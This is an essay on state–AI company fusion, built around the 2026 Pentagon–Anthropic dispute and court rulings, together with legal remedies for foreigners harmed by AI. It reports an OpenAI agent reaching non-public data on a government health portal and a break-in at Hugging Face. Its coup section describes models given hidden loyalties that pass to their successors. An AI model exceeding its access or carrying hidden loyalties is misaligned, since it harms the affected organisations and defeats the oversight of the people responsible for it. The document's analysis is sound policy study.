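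A more careful version concerns services. In P2P Foundation Wiki's *Company-State*, Indy Johar calls the modern form of such power "infrastructural", meaning that companies control systems that governments and economies depend on. The clearest example so far is from 2022, when Elon Musk declined to enable SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly foiled a Ukrainian naval drone attack.

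Frontier AI could create similar dependence. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and Curtis, 2026) argues that companies now sell governments "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models, and that these sales may let the companies decide what sovereignty means. A ministry that buys one of these products may still need the seller for updates.

When foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, Washington made the decision and the company obeyed within hours. London never had such control over the East India Company in Bengal. Letters took months to arrive by sea, and Adam Smith thought it foolish to expect clerks ten thousand miles away to give up their private trade because of an order from home. A state that depends on a foreign AI company today therefore has more reason to worry about that company's government than eighteenth-century Bengal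 did.

Foreign users of AI can also switch to open-weight models, whereas a peasant in Bengal could not choose another tax collector. Dependent states have their own courts and regulators, too. The comparison would be closer if a restriction regime suppressed open models and left each dependent state with two or three approved suppliers. Even then, the companies' interests would differ from those that Smith described. The East India Company taxed Bengal and bought its cloth, so it profited when weavers had nobody else to sell to. An AI company deals with foreigners mostly as a seller. It would want to overcharge them, but it would have little reason to keep them poor, because it earns more when they can afford more.

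An AI company could conceivably gain the power to coerce without a charter. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, but argues that if AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. Police forces and armies might then have to rely on the leader's systems to defend themselves against those same systems. This depends on very fast progress and on one company keeping its lead, but if it happened, the company would be dangerous even without a private army. Keeping several companies level would reduce the danger but, as Cotra acknowledges, it would also tighten the race between them.

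## Does the state control the licensed company, or the company the state?

State–firm fusion means ties of money, staff, secrets and mutual need that make a company and its government hard to separate. Observers disagree about who is then in charge. Some think the state commands the companies, others that the companies have captured the state, partly by presenting themselves as vital to national security, and others that each depends on the other while neither answers to outsiders. Washington can give Anthropic orders far more quickly than London could give them to the East India Company in Bengal, but it also wants Anthropic's products. In 2026 it tried to blacklist the company while looking for ways to use its best model.

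### How the ties form

Procurement is the most visible tie between the state and the companies. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Biddle (2026) calls the relationship intimate in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on records that his publication, The Intercept, sued to obtain. But the sums are small for companies of this size. Spread evenly over two years, Anthropic's agreement would bring in at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can afford to lose that, but it would be much harder hit if the government told the banks, manufacturers and cloud companies that also work for the military to stop doing business with it.

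Classified work also gives the company and the government shared secrets. A company needs cleared staff and buildings to do this work, and officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. A newcomer faces the same wait. Once cleared, the company learns what the government needs and officials learn what the models can do, but neither can tell the public much. The government has good reasons to keep this information secret, since an enemy could use it, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether a contract or a ban was justified.

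People also move between the government and the companies. Paul Nakasone, who ran the National Security Agency until 2024, joined OpenAI's board that year, and Dean Ball went from advising the administration to OpenAI. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer. A government that regulates AI needs people who understand it, and most such people have worked for these companies. But officials who hope for a job at a company have a reason not to anger it.

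Only the state can stop a product. It can refuse an export licence, exclude a supplier from public contracts or, as in June 2026, cut off a model's foreign users. Under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, the president can also make companies accept government orders and fill them first. A company can only refuse to sell or cooperate, which matters less if the government can easily buy something as good elsewhere.

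### What Anthropic refused

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a version built for national security work. The contract terms for this version were looser than those for ordinary customers and permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI rather than a person would direct the killing.

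Both limits existed only on paper. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In the autumn of 2025, while discussing a wider rollout with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead of its own restrictions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. The Pentagon replied that the limits were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered these uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief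 from defence department’s advance*.

The Pentagon had a reasonable point that voters elect a government, not a software supplier, to decide how the army fights. In December Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company for permission if they needed an exception, which Under Secretary Emil Michael later described as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. No commander would want to wait for permission from a company. But a promise to obey the law offers little protection where the law is out of date, and in secret programmes the government's own lawyers often decide what the law allows.

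Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop anyone connected with the Pentagon from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

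Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. Anthropic estimated that these measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in sales in 2026.

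Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum in which Michael called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. The next morning Michael messaged Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Lin heard the case about a 2010 procurement law. Three D.C. Circuit judges heard the case about the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and that case ended in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

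| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Procurement law of 2010 | Supply chain act of 2018 |
| First ruling | Blocked the measures in March | Declined in April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Ended this designation, the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

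Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing. The 2010 law concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Michael had warned of "backdoors" through which Anthropic could disable Claude during a war, but the evidence showed that the company cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin also found that the law did not let Hegseth order contractors to boycott the company.

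The appeals court majority accepted the argument about trust. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also took seriously the possibility that a model would shut down during an operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Proof that Anthropic cannot alter a delivered model does not fully answer his concerns, because the company could train the next one differently. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and Lin pointed out that officials had never explained why those tests would miss the problem.

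When the judges heard arguments in May, Katsas and Neomi Rao dwelt on how unpredictable and opaque AI is, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those concerns would apply equally to OpenAI or Google. If opacity and official distrust are enough, the Pentagon can exclude almost any AI developer it falls out with. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

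Lin's ruling did not end the ban because the two designations were separate. Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and its contractors (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). As of September, the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

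On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own work and from the work contractors do for it. Civilian agencies can use Claude, and contractors can buy it for other purposes.

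### OpenAI's classified contract

On the day the administration blacklisted Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work. In *Our agreement with The Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same deal to all AI companies.

OpenAI said it had kept much the same limits as Anthropic, with no mass surveillance of Americans and no AI directing autonomous weapons. It accepted the clause on lawful uses and tied these limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. It said it would also enforce them technically, by running the models in the cloud behind its own safety filters and involving its own cleared staff. A few days later, after criticism, it added more explicit wording on domestic surveillance. Amodei, whose company had just lost the customer to OpenAI, told his employees that this safety layer was "safety theater". Outsiders could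 not check who was right because OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract.

If OpenAI described the arrangement accurately, it kept more practical control over its model than Anthropic had. OpenAI could filter requests as they arrived and refuse one in the middle of an operation, whereas Anthropic handed over its model and could no longer see how it was used. The Pentagon would then have excluded the supplier that was less able to interfere. That supports Lin's view that officials objected mainly to Anthropic's public defiance, though they may also have trusted OpenAI more.

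The Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates" in an earlier $200 million contract, according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the signed version did not contain the phrase. On 31 August 2026, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to the AI tools it approves for unclassified work (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

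### When the government buys shares

A government that owns part of a company gains from its success, whether or not it can give the company orders. In August 2025 the United States agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433 million new shares in the chipmaker Intel, about 10 percent of the company. Officials had already awarded Intel this money, $5.7 billion in grants and $3.2 billion through a programme to make chips for the military. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his investments in Chinese companies.

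The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel owns less than 51 percent of its chip factories. Selling the factories could therefore dilute the other shareholders, which gives Intel a reason to keep the factories. Taxpayers get a share of any recovery, which a grant would not have given them. But the government, which sets export rules and tariffs for the whole chip industry, now has a financial stake in one of its companies, much as it collects revenue from Nvidia's sales to China. Intel warned investors that the stake could hurt its business abroad, where it earned 76 percent of its revenue.

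The best-known state investors in American AI developers are foreign. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Washington's arrangement with Anthropic after the June shutdown involved services rather than shares. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a federal guarantee could make borrowing for data centres cheaper. She soon withdrew the remark, and the company said it did not want a guarantee. A guarantee can tie a state to a company more tightly than shares do, because taxpayers have to pay the lenders if the company cannot. Parliament faced a similar problem when it rescued the East India Company.

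### China's champions

In 2017 China's science ministry publicly named four national AI champions and gave each a field: Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba city management, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. SenseTime joined them in 2018 for computer vision. Of these five, only Alibaba is among the developers of China's best-known frontier models today. The others include Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which did not exist when the ministry made its choices, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and was not chosen. Being chosen evidently did not keep the champions ahead of newcomers.

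Beijing also holds "special management shares" in some internet companies, usually stakes of about 1 percent that come with a board seat. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Such a stake is worth little as an investment and carries few votes, so its purpose is to give officials information and a voice in decisions. Other state money looks more like ordinary investment. In 2025 funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, which gave these cities a reason to want it to succeed.

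Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to undergo a security assessment and register, which gives officials control over what models say to the Chinese public. A 2024 technical standard includes a test with at least 500 forbidden questions and at least 500 harmless ones. A model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of the harmless ones. Chinese regulators and the Pentagon are both trying to decide what a private company's model will answer, although the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals and the regulators want more on certain subjects.

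These rules cover only services available to the public in China, so they do not stop a company from publishing its weights for foreigners, but export law could. In 2020 China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began reviewing whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, had complied with the export rules. Chinese authorities had reportedly also restricted foreign travel by some DeepSeek employees. None of this kept Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

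China can punish a critic more thoroughly than Washington can. In November 2020 regulators halted the $37 billion stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. Ant had no realistic chance of overturning the decision in court. Anthropic, by contrast, sued within days of its designation, won one of its two cases and listed its shares the same year. But the Chinese state also needs its developers, because it wants to depend less on American technology and can't get a frontier model just by ordering companies to build one.

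### National security as a lobbying argument

The leading developers spend little on registered lobbying. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in 2024, nearly seven times the previous year's total but a tiny fraction of its costs. Political donations are much larger. The companies' most useful political tool may be the argument that their country will lose to China if it regulates them.

The law professor Gilad Abiri criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). This is his term for the belief that a state must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. OpenAI, for example, warned the White House in March 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri objects that deregulation cannot secure a lasting lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He thinks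 the belief persists because it suits politicians who prefer simple stories and companies that dislike oversight.

Abiri shows that companies and officials use the same language, but this does not prove that officials got it from the companies. American politicians had their own reasons to worry about China. The argument about beating China has also failed at times. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters said was necessary to beat China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

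A developer can also weaken its own position by persuading officials that its model is essential to national security, because they may then conclude that they cannot leave the developer in charge of it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act followed that logic.

### Who commands whom?

The cases of 2026 show that the American state can stop a developer far more easily than it can direct one. It took Anthropic's best models off the market and drove Claude out of the Pentagon, but it did not get Anthropic to drop the two limits and never carried out the threat to compel the company. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May officials were defending the designation in court while trying to work out how to adopt Mythos against cyber threats. By then the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use Mythos. The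 government found that it could replace Claude in most military work but could not replace Mythos for finding software flaws.

The AI industry does not seem to control the state. Instead, individual companies win particular favours, and lose them when they quarrel with the president. There is some evidence of capture, such as the lobbying that preceded the shorter review of new models and Nvidia's permission to sell chips to China. But an industry that had captured the state would probably not have let it blacklist Anthropic, one of its leading members. Industry associations, and employees of rivals OpenAI and Google, filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

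Mutual dependence fits these facts best. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay on the global governance of AI, argues that the two sides hold different kinds of power. States control markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast, and with which safeguards, and neither side can easily do the other's part.

The claim that neither the state nor the company answers to outsiders is too strong for the United States. Lin made the government defend its reasons in public, and The Intercept forced it to release contracts. People in China have no comparable courts or press. But the claim holds up well for people abroad, even in the American case. Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep a limit that protected Americans from mass surveillance. Its terms still allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence,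 and nobody in the negotiations represented foreigners.

### Could fusion help a small group seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the danger could be greatest at home. Seizing a country has always required the help of many people, including soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a head of state or the head of an AI company would no longer need their consent.

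They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone inside a developer could give its models a secret loyalty, which the models might pass on when they help build their successors. Or a few people could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else has weaker models.

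A restriction regime would make some of this easier. If one or two companies build the systems for the army and the ministries, a plotter has fewer people to win over, and secrecy means fewer people might notice the plot. Fusion of state and company would also combine the head of state's command of the army with the company's control over how its models behave.

Each side in the Pentagon dispute identified part of the problem. A clause that allows every lawful use removes the supplier as a check on a government that misreads the law. But a supplier that could secretly change military models would also be dangerous. The Pentagon said it feared this from Anthropic, though Lin found no evidence for it. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and outside experts to check the models for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy from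 several companies, which conflicts with blacklisting a leading supplier.

The argument depends on AI that can replace most of the people a government relies on, but armies still need soldiers, who can disobey. Courts, elections and rival companies would also obstruct a plotter. Another proposed remedy, giving more people access to the strongest models, could make other kinds of misuse more likely. But the precautions would have to be in place before AI can replace officials and soldiers, because those it has replaced can no longer refuse an order.

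## What can people abroad do in law when a licensed AI company harms them?

Nobody represented foreigners when the Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated over Claude, but foreigners can sue a licensed company that harms them. Their chances depend on the kind of harm. Suppose a public hospital in Kenya rents a frontier model from a licensed company in San Francisco, and the model misreads a chart and recommends a dose that kills a patient. The patient's family could sue in several places, though every route is slow. If the US government instead forbade the company to serve foreigners and the hospital lost the model overnight, the hospital would have almost no remedy, even if patients suffered as a result.

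### When the hospital loses access

A claim for breach of contract would probably fail. California's civil code excuses a company from a contractual duty that the law prevents it from performing, even if the company promised not to use that excuse. The hospital might get back fees it paid in advance, but software contracts usually rule out compensation for larger losses, such as the cost of cancelled operations. American customers had a better argument in June 2026, because the order covered only foreigners but Anthropic cut off Americans too.

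The hospital might also have to sue in San Francisco. In *Kahn v. Anthropic, PBC* (2026), an American subscriber suing over usage limits alleges that he and others in his position agreed to the exclusive jurisdiction of the courts there. The hospital's contract may well contain a similar clause.

Suing the US government would be no easier. People usually challenge American regulators under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted export-control decisions from it. A court can still hear a claim that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic used the First Amendment to defeat one of the Pentagon's two designations. The hospital could not rely on the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. It could argue that officials exceeded their powers because using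 a model remotely is not an export, but if the government soon withdrew the order, as it did in June 2026, a court would probably never decide the question.

### Suing for the death in California

The patient's family could sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product. American courts have advantages for people without much money, because lawyers often work for a share of the award and the loser usually does not pay the winner's legal fees. Each side must also hand over relevant internal documents, which in an AI case may be the only proof that the company knew about a fault.

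People can always sue a company where it has its headquarters, but under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, an American judge may dismiss the case if a foreign court would be more suitable. Judges give less weight to a foreigner's choice of an American court than to an American's.

The best-known example is the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal. Lawyers filed about 145 suits in the United States against Union Carbide, which owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant. India's government asked the American courts to keep the case, arguing that Indian courts were too slow and poorly equipped to handle it. In 1986 a judge in New York sent the case to India because the plant, the victims and most of the witnesses were there, but required Union Carbide to accept the jurisdiction of the Indian courts. India sought more than $3 billion and settled in 1989 for $470 million. More than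 half a million people eventually shared the money, so the average payment was under $1,000 before interest.

An AI developer could not so easily argue that the evidence was abroad, since its engineers and test records would be in California. But a Californian court could still decide that the case belonged abroad. Shiley designed and made heart valves in California that failed in patients in Norway and Sweden. The families sued in California, but in 1991 the state's highest court agreed that Scandinavian courts should hear the cases. The Kenyan family would therefore have a real chance of keeping its case in California, but no guarantee.

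The family would also have to prove that the model caused the death. The company could reply that a doctor should have checked the dose, or that the hospital had used the model in a way its contract prohibited.

Carelessness may be easier to prove when an AI developer's agent breaks into the computers of an organisation that never bought anything from the developer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task reached non-public data on Australia's Medicare portal, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) reports that the files held aggregate statistics on health spending. Officials found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, but they criticised OpenAI for taking about three months to tell them.

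Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying that such models have "gone rogue". They argue that in the July break-in at Hugging Face, people failed by reducing the models' safeguards and by not isolating the test environment adequately. A negligence claim requires mistakes of this kind. Australia might still recover little, because it would have to show what the loss of some aggregate statistics had cost it.

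### If the company was working for the American government

A company that works for the US government has further defences. In 1988 the Supreme Court considered a suit over a Marine pilot who drowned after his helicopter crashed, allegedly because he could not open the escape hatch. The Court held that a contractor is not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned officials of any dangers that it knew about and they did not.

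A licence to sell a model would not normally meet this test, because officials who check whether a model can hack computers do not specify how it should answer questions about drug doses. The defence would help the company much more if the Pentagon had ordered a special version of the model and that version wrongly chose the hospital as a target.

Courts have also protected contractors that take part in combat operations. In 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed Iraqis' claims against the contractors Titan and CACI over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, because the companies had worked under military command. Later courts have disagreed about how far this protection goes. In 2024 a jury in Virginia ordered CACI to pay $42 million to three other former prisoners, sixteen years after their case began. CACI (2026) argues that a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026 helps its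 appeal.

The family could not sue the US government instead. The law that lets people claim damages for officials' negligence excludes injuries suffered abroad, even if the officials made their mistake in Washington.

### The end of most human rights suits in American courts

The Supreme Court ruling that CACI relies on concerned the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". A mistaken drug dose has never qualified as such a wrong, but the statute would have mattered if a foreign government had used the model to identify which of the hospital's patients had joined protests and had then tortured them.

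Foreigners rarely used the Alien Tort Statute for almost two hundred years. In 1980, an appeals court let a Paraguayan family sue a Paraguayan police official for torture. The Supreme Court left room for a few such claims in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), but it later rejected one group of claimants after another.

| Case | The claim | What the Supreme Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Kiobel* (2013) | Shell helped Nigeria's military rulers attack protesters | The statute does not cover violations that take place abroad |
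| *Jesner* (2018) | Jordan's Arab Bank helped to finance terrorist attacks | Foreign companies are not liable |
| *Nestlé* (2021) | Nestlé and Cargill aided child slavery on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast | General business decisions made in the United States are not enough |
| *Cisco* (2026) | Cisco helped China find and torture Falun Gong members | Courts may not create new rights to sue under the statute |

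Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, sued Cisco in 2011. They alleged that its engineers in San Jose had helped design the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that Chinese officials used to find believers. Cisco claimed in a 2008 presentation that its products could identify over 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*). Because Cisco was American and much of the alleged work took place in California, the earlier rulings did not clearly defeat the claim.

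The U.S. Supreme Court went further than those rulings in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, argued that only Congress should create rights to sue, and that almost any claim of this kind could interfere with foreign policy. She left open three claims that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century, for piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it.

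The torture victims could not rely on the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 either. The Act lets victims sue a person who tortured them, or ordered the torture, on behalf of a foreign state. But the court held in *Cisco* that it does not cover people who only helped, and an earlier ruling had established that it does not cover companies.

Few victims ever won a final judgment under the Alien Tort Statute, but Barrett's opinion acknowledges that many obtained large settlements, so their main loss is bargaining power. Companies had reason to complain that the cases were expensive and could last for years whatever their merits, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) points out. But the Falun Gong members had waited fifteen years without a trial of their allegations. David Scheffer,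 a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief supporting them, criticised the ruling in Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026).

Victims can still use American laws on human trafficking or bring claims under foreign law, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026). Torture victims, for example, could ask a judge in California to apply the law of the country where they were tortured. The company would ask the judge to send the case to that country's courts, but the judge might hesitate to leave the victims to the courts of the government they accuse.

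### Parent companies in London, Vancouver and The Hague

Courts in other countries have become more willing to hear claims against their own countries' companies for harm abroad. The usual obstacle is that a parent company is not responsible for its subsidiary's debts or wrongs just because it owns the shares. Claimants therefore argue that the parent itself was careless.

In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued Vedanta in London over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The UK Supreme Court let the case proceed, holding that a parent company may owe a duty of care if it takes over, supervises or advises on the operation that did the damage. The court considered Zambia the natural place for a trial but accepted that the villagers could not get justice there, because they were too poor to pay for the case and few Zambian lawyers could handle it. Vedanta settled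 in 2021 without admitting liability.

The same court applied this reasoning in *Okpabi v. Shell* (2021), which concerned more than 40,000 Nigerians whose communities had suffered oil spills. It criticised the lower courts for judging Shell's control over its subsidiary before the claimants had seen the company's internal documents. Even so, the main trial had not begun ten years after the first claims.

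In *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020), the Canadian Supreme Court voted five to four to let Eritrean workers base claims directly on international law, which the American Supreme Court has now almost ruled out. The workers alleged that they had been forced to work at a mine partly owned by Nevsun, a Vancouver company. The two sides settled that year, so no court decided whether the claims should succeed.

Dutch courts have issued a final ruling that a company was liable for harm abroad. Four Nigerian farmers and an environmental group sued Shell in 2008. In 2021 an appeals court in The Hague held Shell's Nigerian subsidiary liable for two spills and ordered both it and its parent company to install a leak detection system on one pipeline. Shell later paid €15 million to three villages. But Esther Kiobel, who had lost in the US Supreme Court, also lost in The Hague in 2022, because the judges found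 too little evidence that Shell had bribed witnesses against her husband.

People suing over harm from AI would have little trouble showing that the parent company was involved, because it usually trains the model itself. Jurisdiction would be harder to establish, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. A British court could readily hear a claim against Google DeepMind's London company, but a claim against OpenAI would need some other connection to Britain, such as an injury there. British courts can also decline a case against a British company if another country is clearly more suitable, a power they regained when Britain left the European Union.

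### Suing in Kenya

Courts in the victims' own country may be more useful than they seem. Kenyan judges have repeatedly rejected Meta's argument that it can't be sued there because it is a foreign company. Content moderators who worked for its Kenyan contractor sued over their conditions and dismissal, and in 2024 the Court of Appeal held that they could sue Meta itself. In 2022 Abrham Meareg, whose father was murdered in Ethiopia after Facebook users posted threats against him, sued Meta for promoting violent content. He and his fellow claimants want the company to pay about $1.6 billion into a fund for victims. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear their case, but deciding that alone had taken more than two years.

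Suing at home avoids an argument over whether Kenya is the right place for the case. The family may still need evidence from San Francisco. American law lets a person litigating abroad ask a federal court to order an American company to hand over documents or answer questions. The judge may refuse, but an order could give a Kenyan claimant some of the benefits of an American trial.

A Kenyan judgment is worth little unless the company has money in Kenya or an American court enforces it. California generally enforces foreign awards of damages if the trial was fair, but the relevant law does not cover fines or orders to change a product. Ecuadorian villagers struggled to collect a judgment against Chevron. They had sued Texaco, which Chevron later bought, in New York in 1993 over oil pollution, and Texaco persuaded the court that the case belonged in Ecuador. Courts there later ordered Chevron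 to pay $9.5 billion. In 2014 an American judge found that the villagers' lawyer had obtained this judgment through fraud and bribery, and barred them from profiting from it in the United States. The fraud makes this case unusual, but Chevron also had almost nothing in Ecuador that the villagers could seize.

### What Europe's new rules add

The family would be in a stronger position if the hospital were in Portugal. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI used over the internet. The family would have to show that the model was defective and caused the death, but not that anyone had been careless. The directive makes the manufacturer liable, unlike nuclear law, which protects suppliers by making plant operators liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family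 can pursue its EU importer or authorised representative.

The directive also makes proof easier. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court can also presume that a defect exists, or that it caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

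The hospital could not claim, because the directive compensates only people. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not loss of access to a service. Developers may also dispute whether bad advice makes a product defective. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, rather than minutes. An AI model is different, because a company designs it to produce advice for a particular user, but the courts have not yet settled whether bad advice makes it defective.

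The directive would do little for the family in Kenya. Even if they found a European company to sue, a court in the EU would normally apply Kenyan law to the claim.

Another European measure would have helped more people. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. It would have covered claims by organisations as well as people. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

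In 2024 the EU adopted a due-diligence directive that required large companies to look for and prevent human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains, and set a common rule on when victims could claim damages. In 2026 the EU removed that rule, delayed the duties until July 2029, and raised the size thresholds. The duties now apply to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in sales, and to foreign companies with the same sales inside the EU. The largest American developers may meet the sales threshold. But the directive largely excludes what customers do with a product, so it would probably not cover a government's use of a model to find dissidents.

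### When the licensing state has to answer

Kenya could try to hold the United States responsible for what its licensed company did. Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a licence does not make a company's acts those of the state. The state is responsible if the company was exercising governmental powers, such as running a prison, or was acting on the state's instructions or under its control.

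The test for control is strict. The United States had financed, trained and armed rebels in Nicaragua, but in 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) refused to attribute all their abuses to the country because it had not controlled the operations in which the rebels committed them. Contracts, shared secrets and even part-ownership would therefore not make the United States responsible for a model's mistaken advice to a hospital.

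Cutting off the hospital, by contrast, would plainly be an act of the United States, but states generally have no duty to trade with one another. In the same case, the ICJ found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the general rule against intervention, though it did breach a friendship treaty between the two countries. A dependent state would similarly need a treaty promising access.

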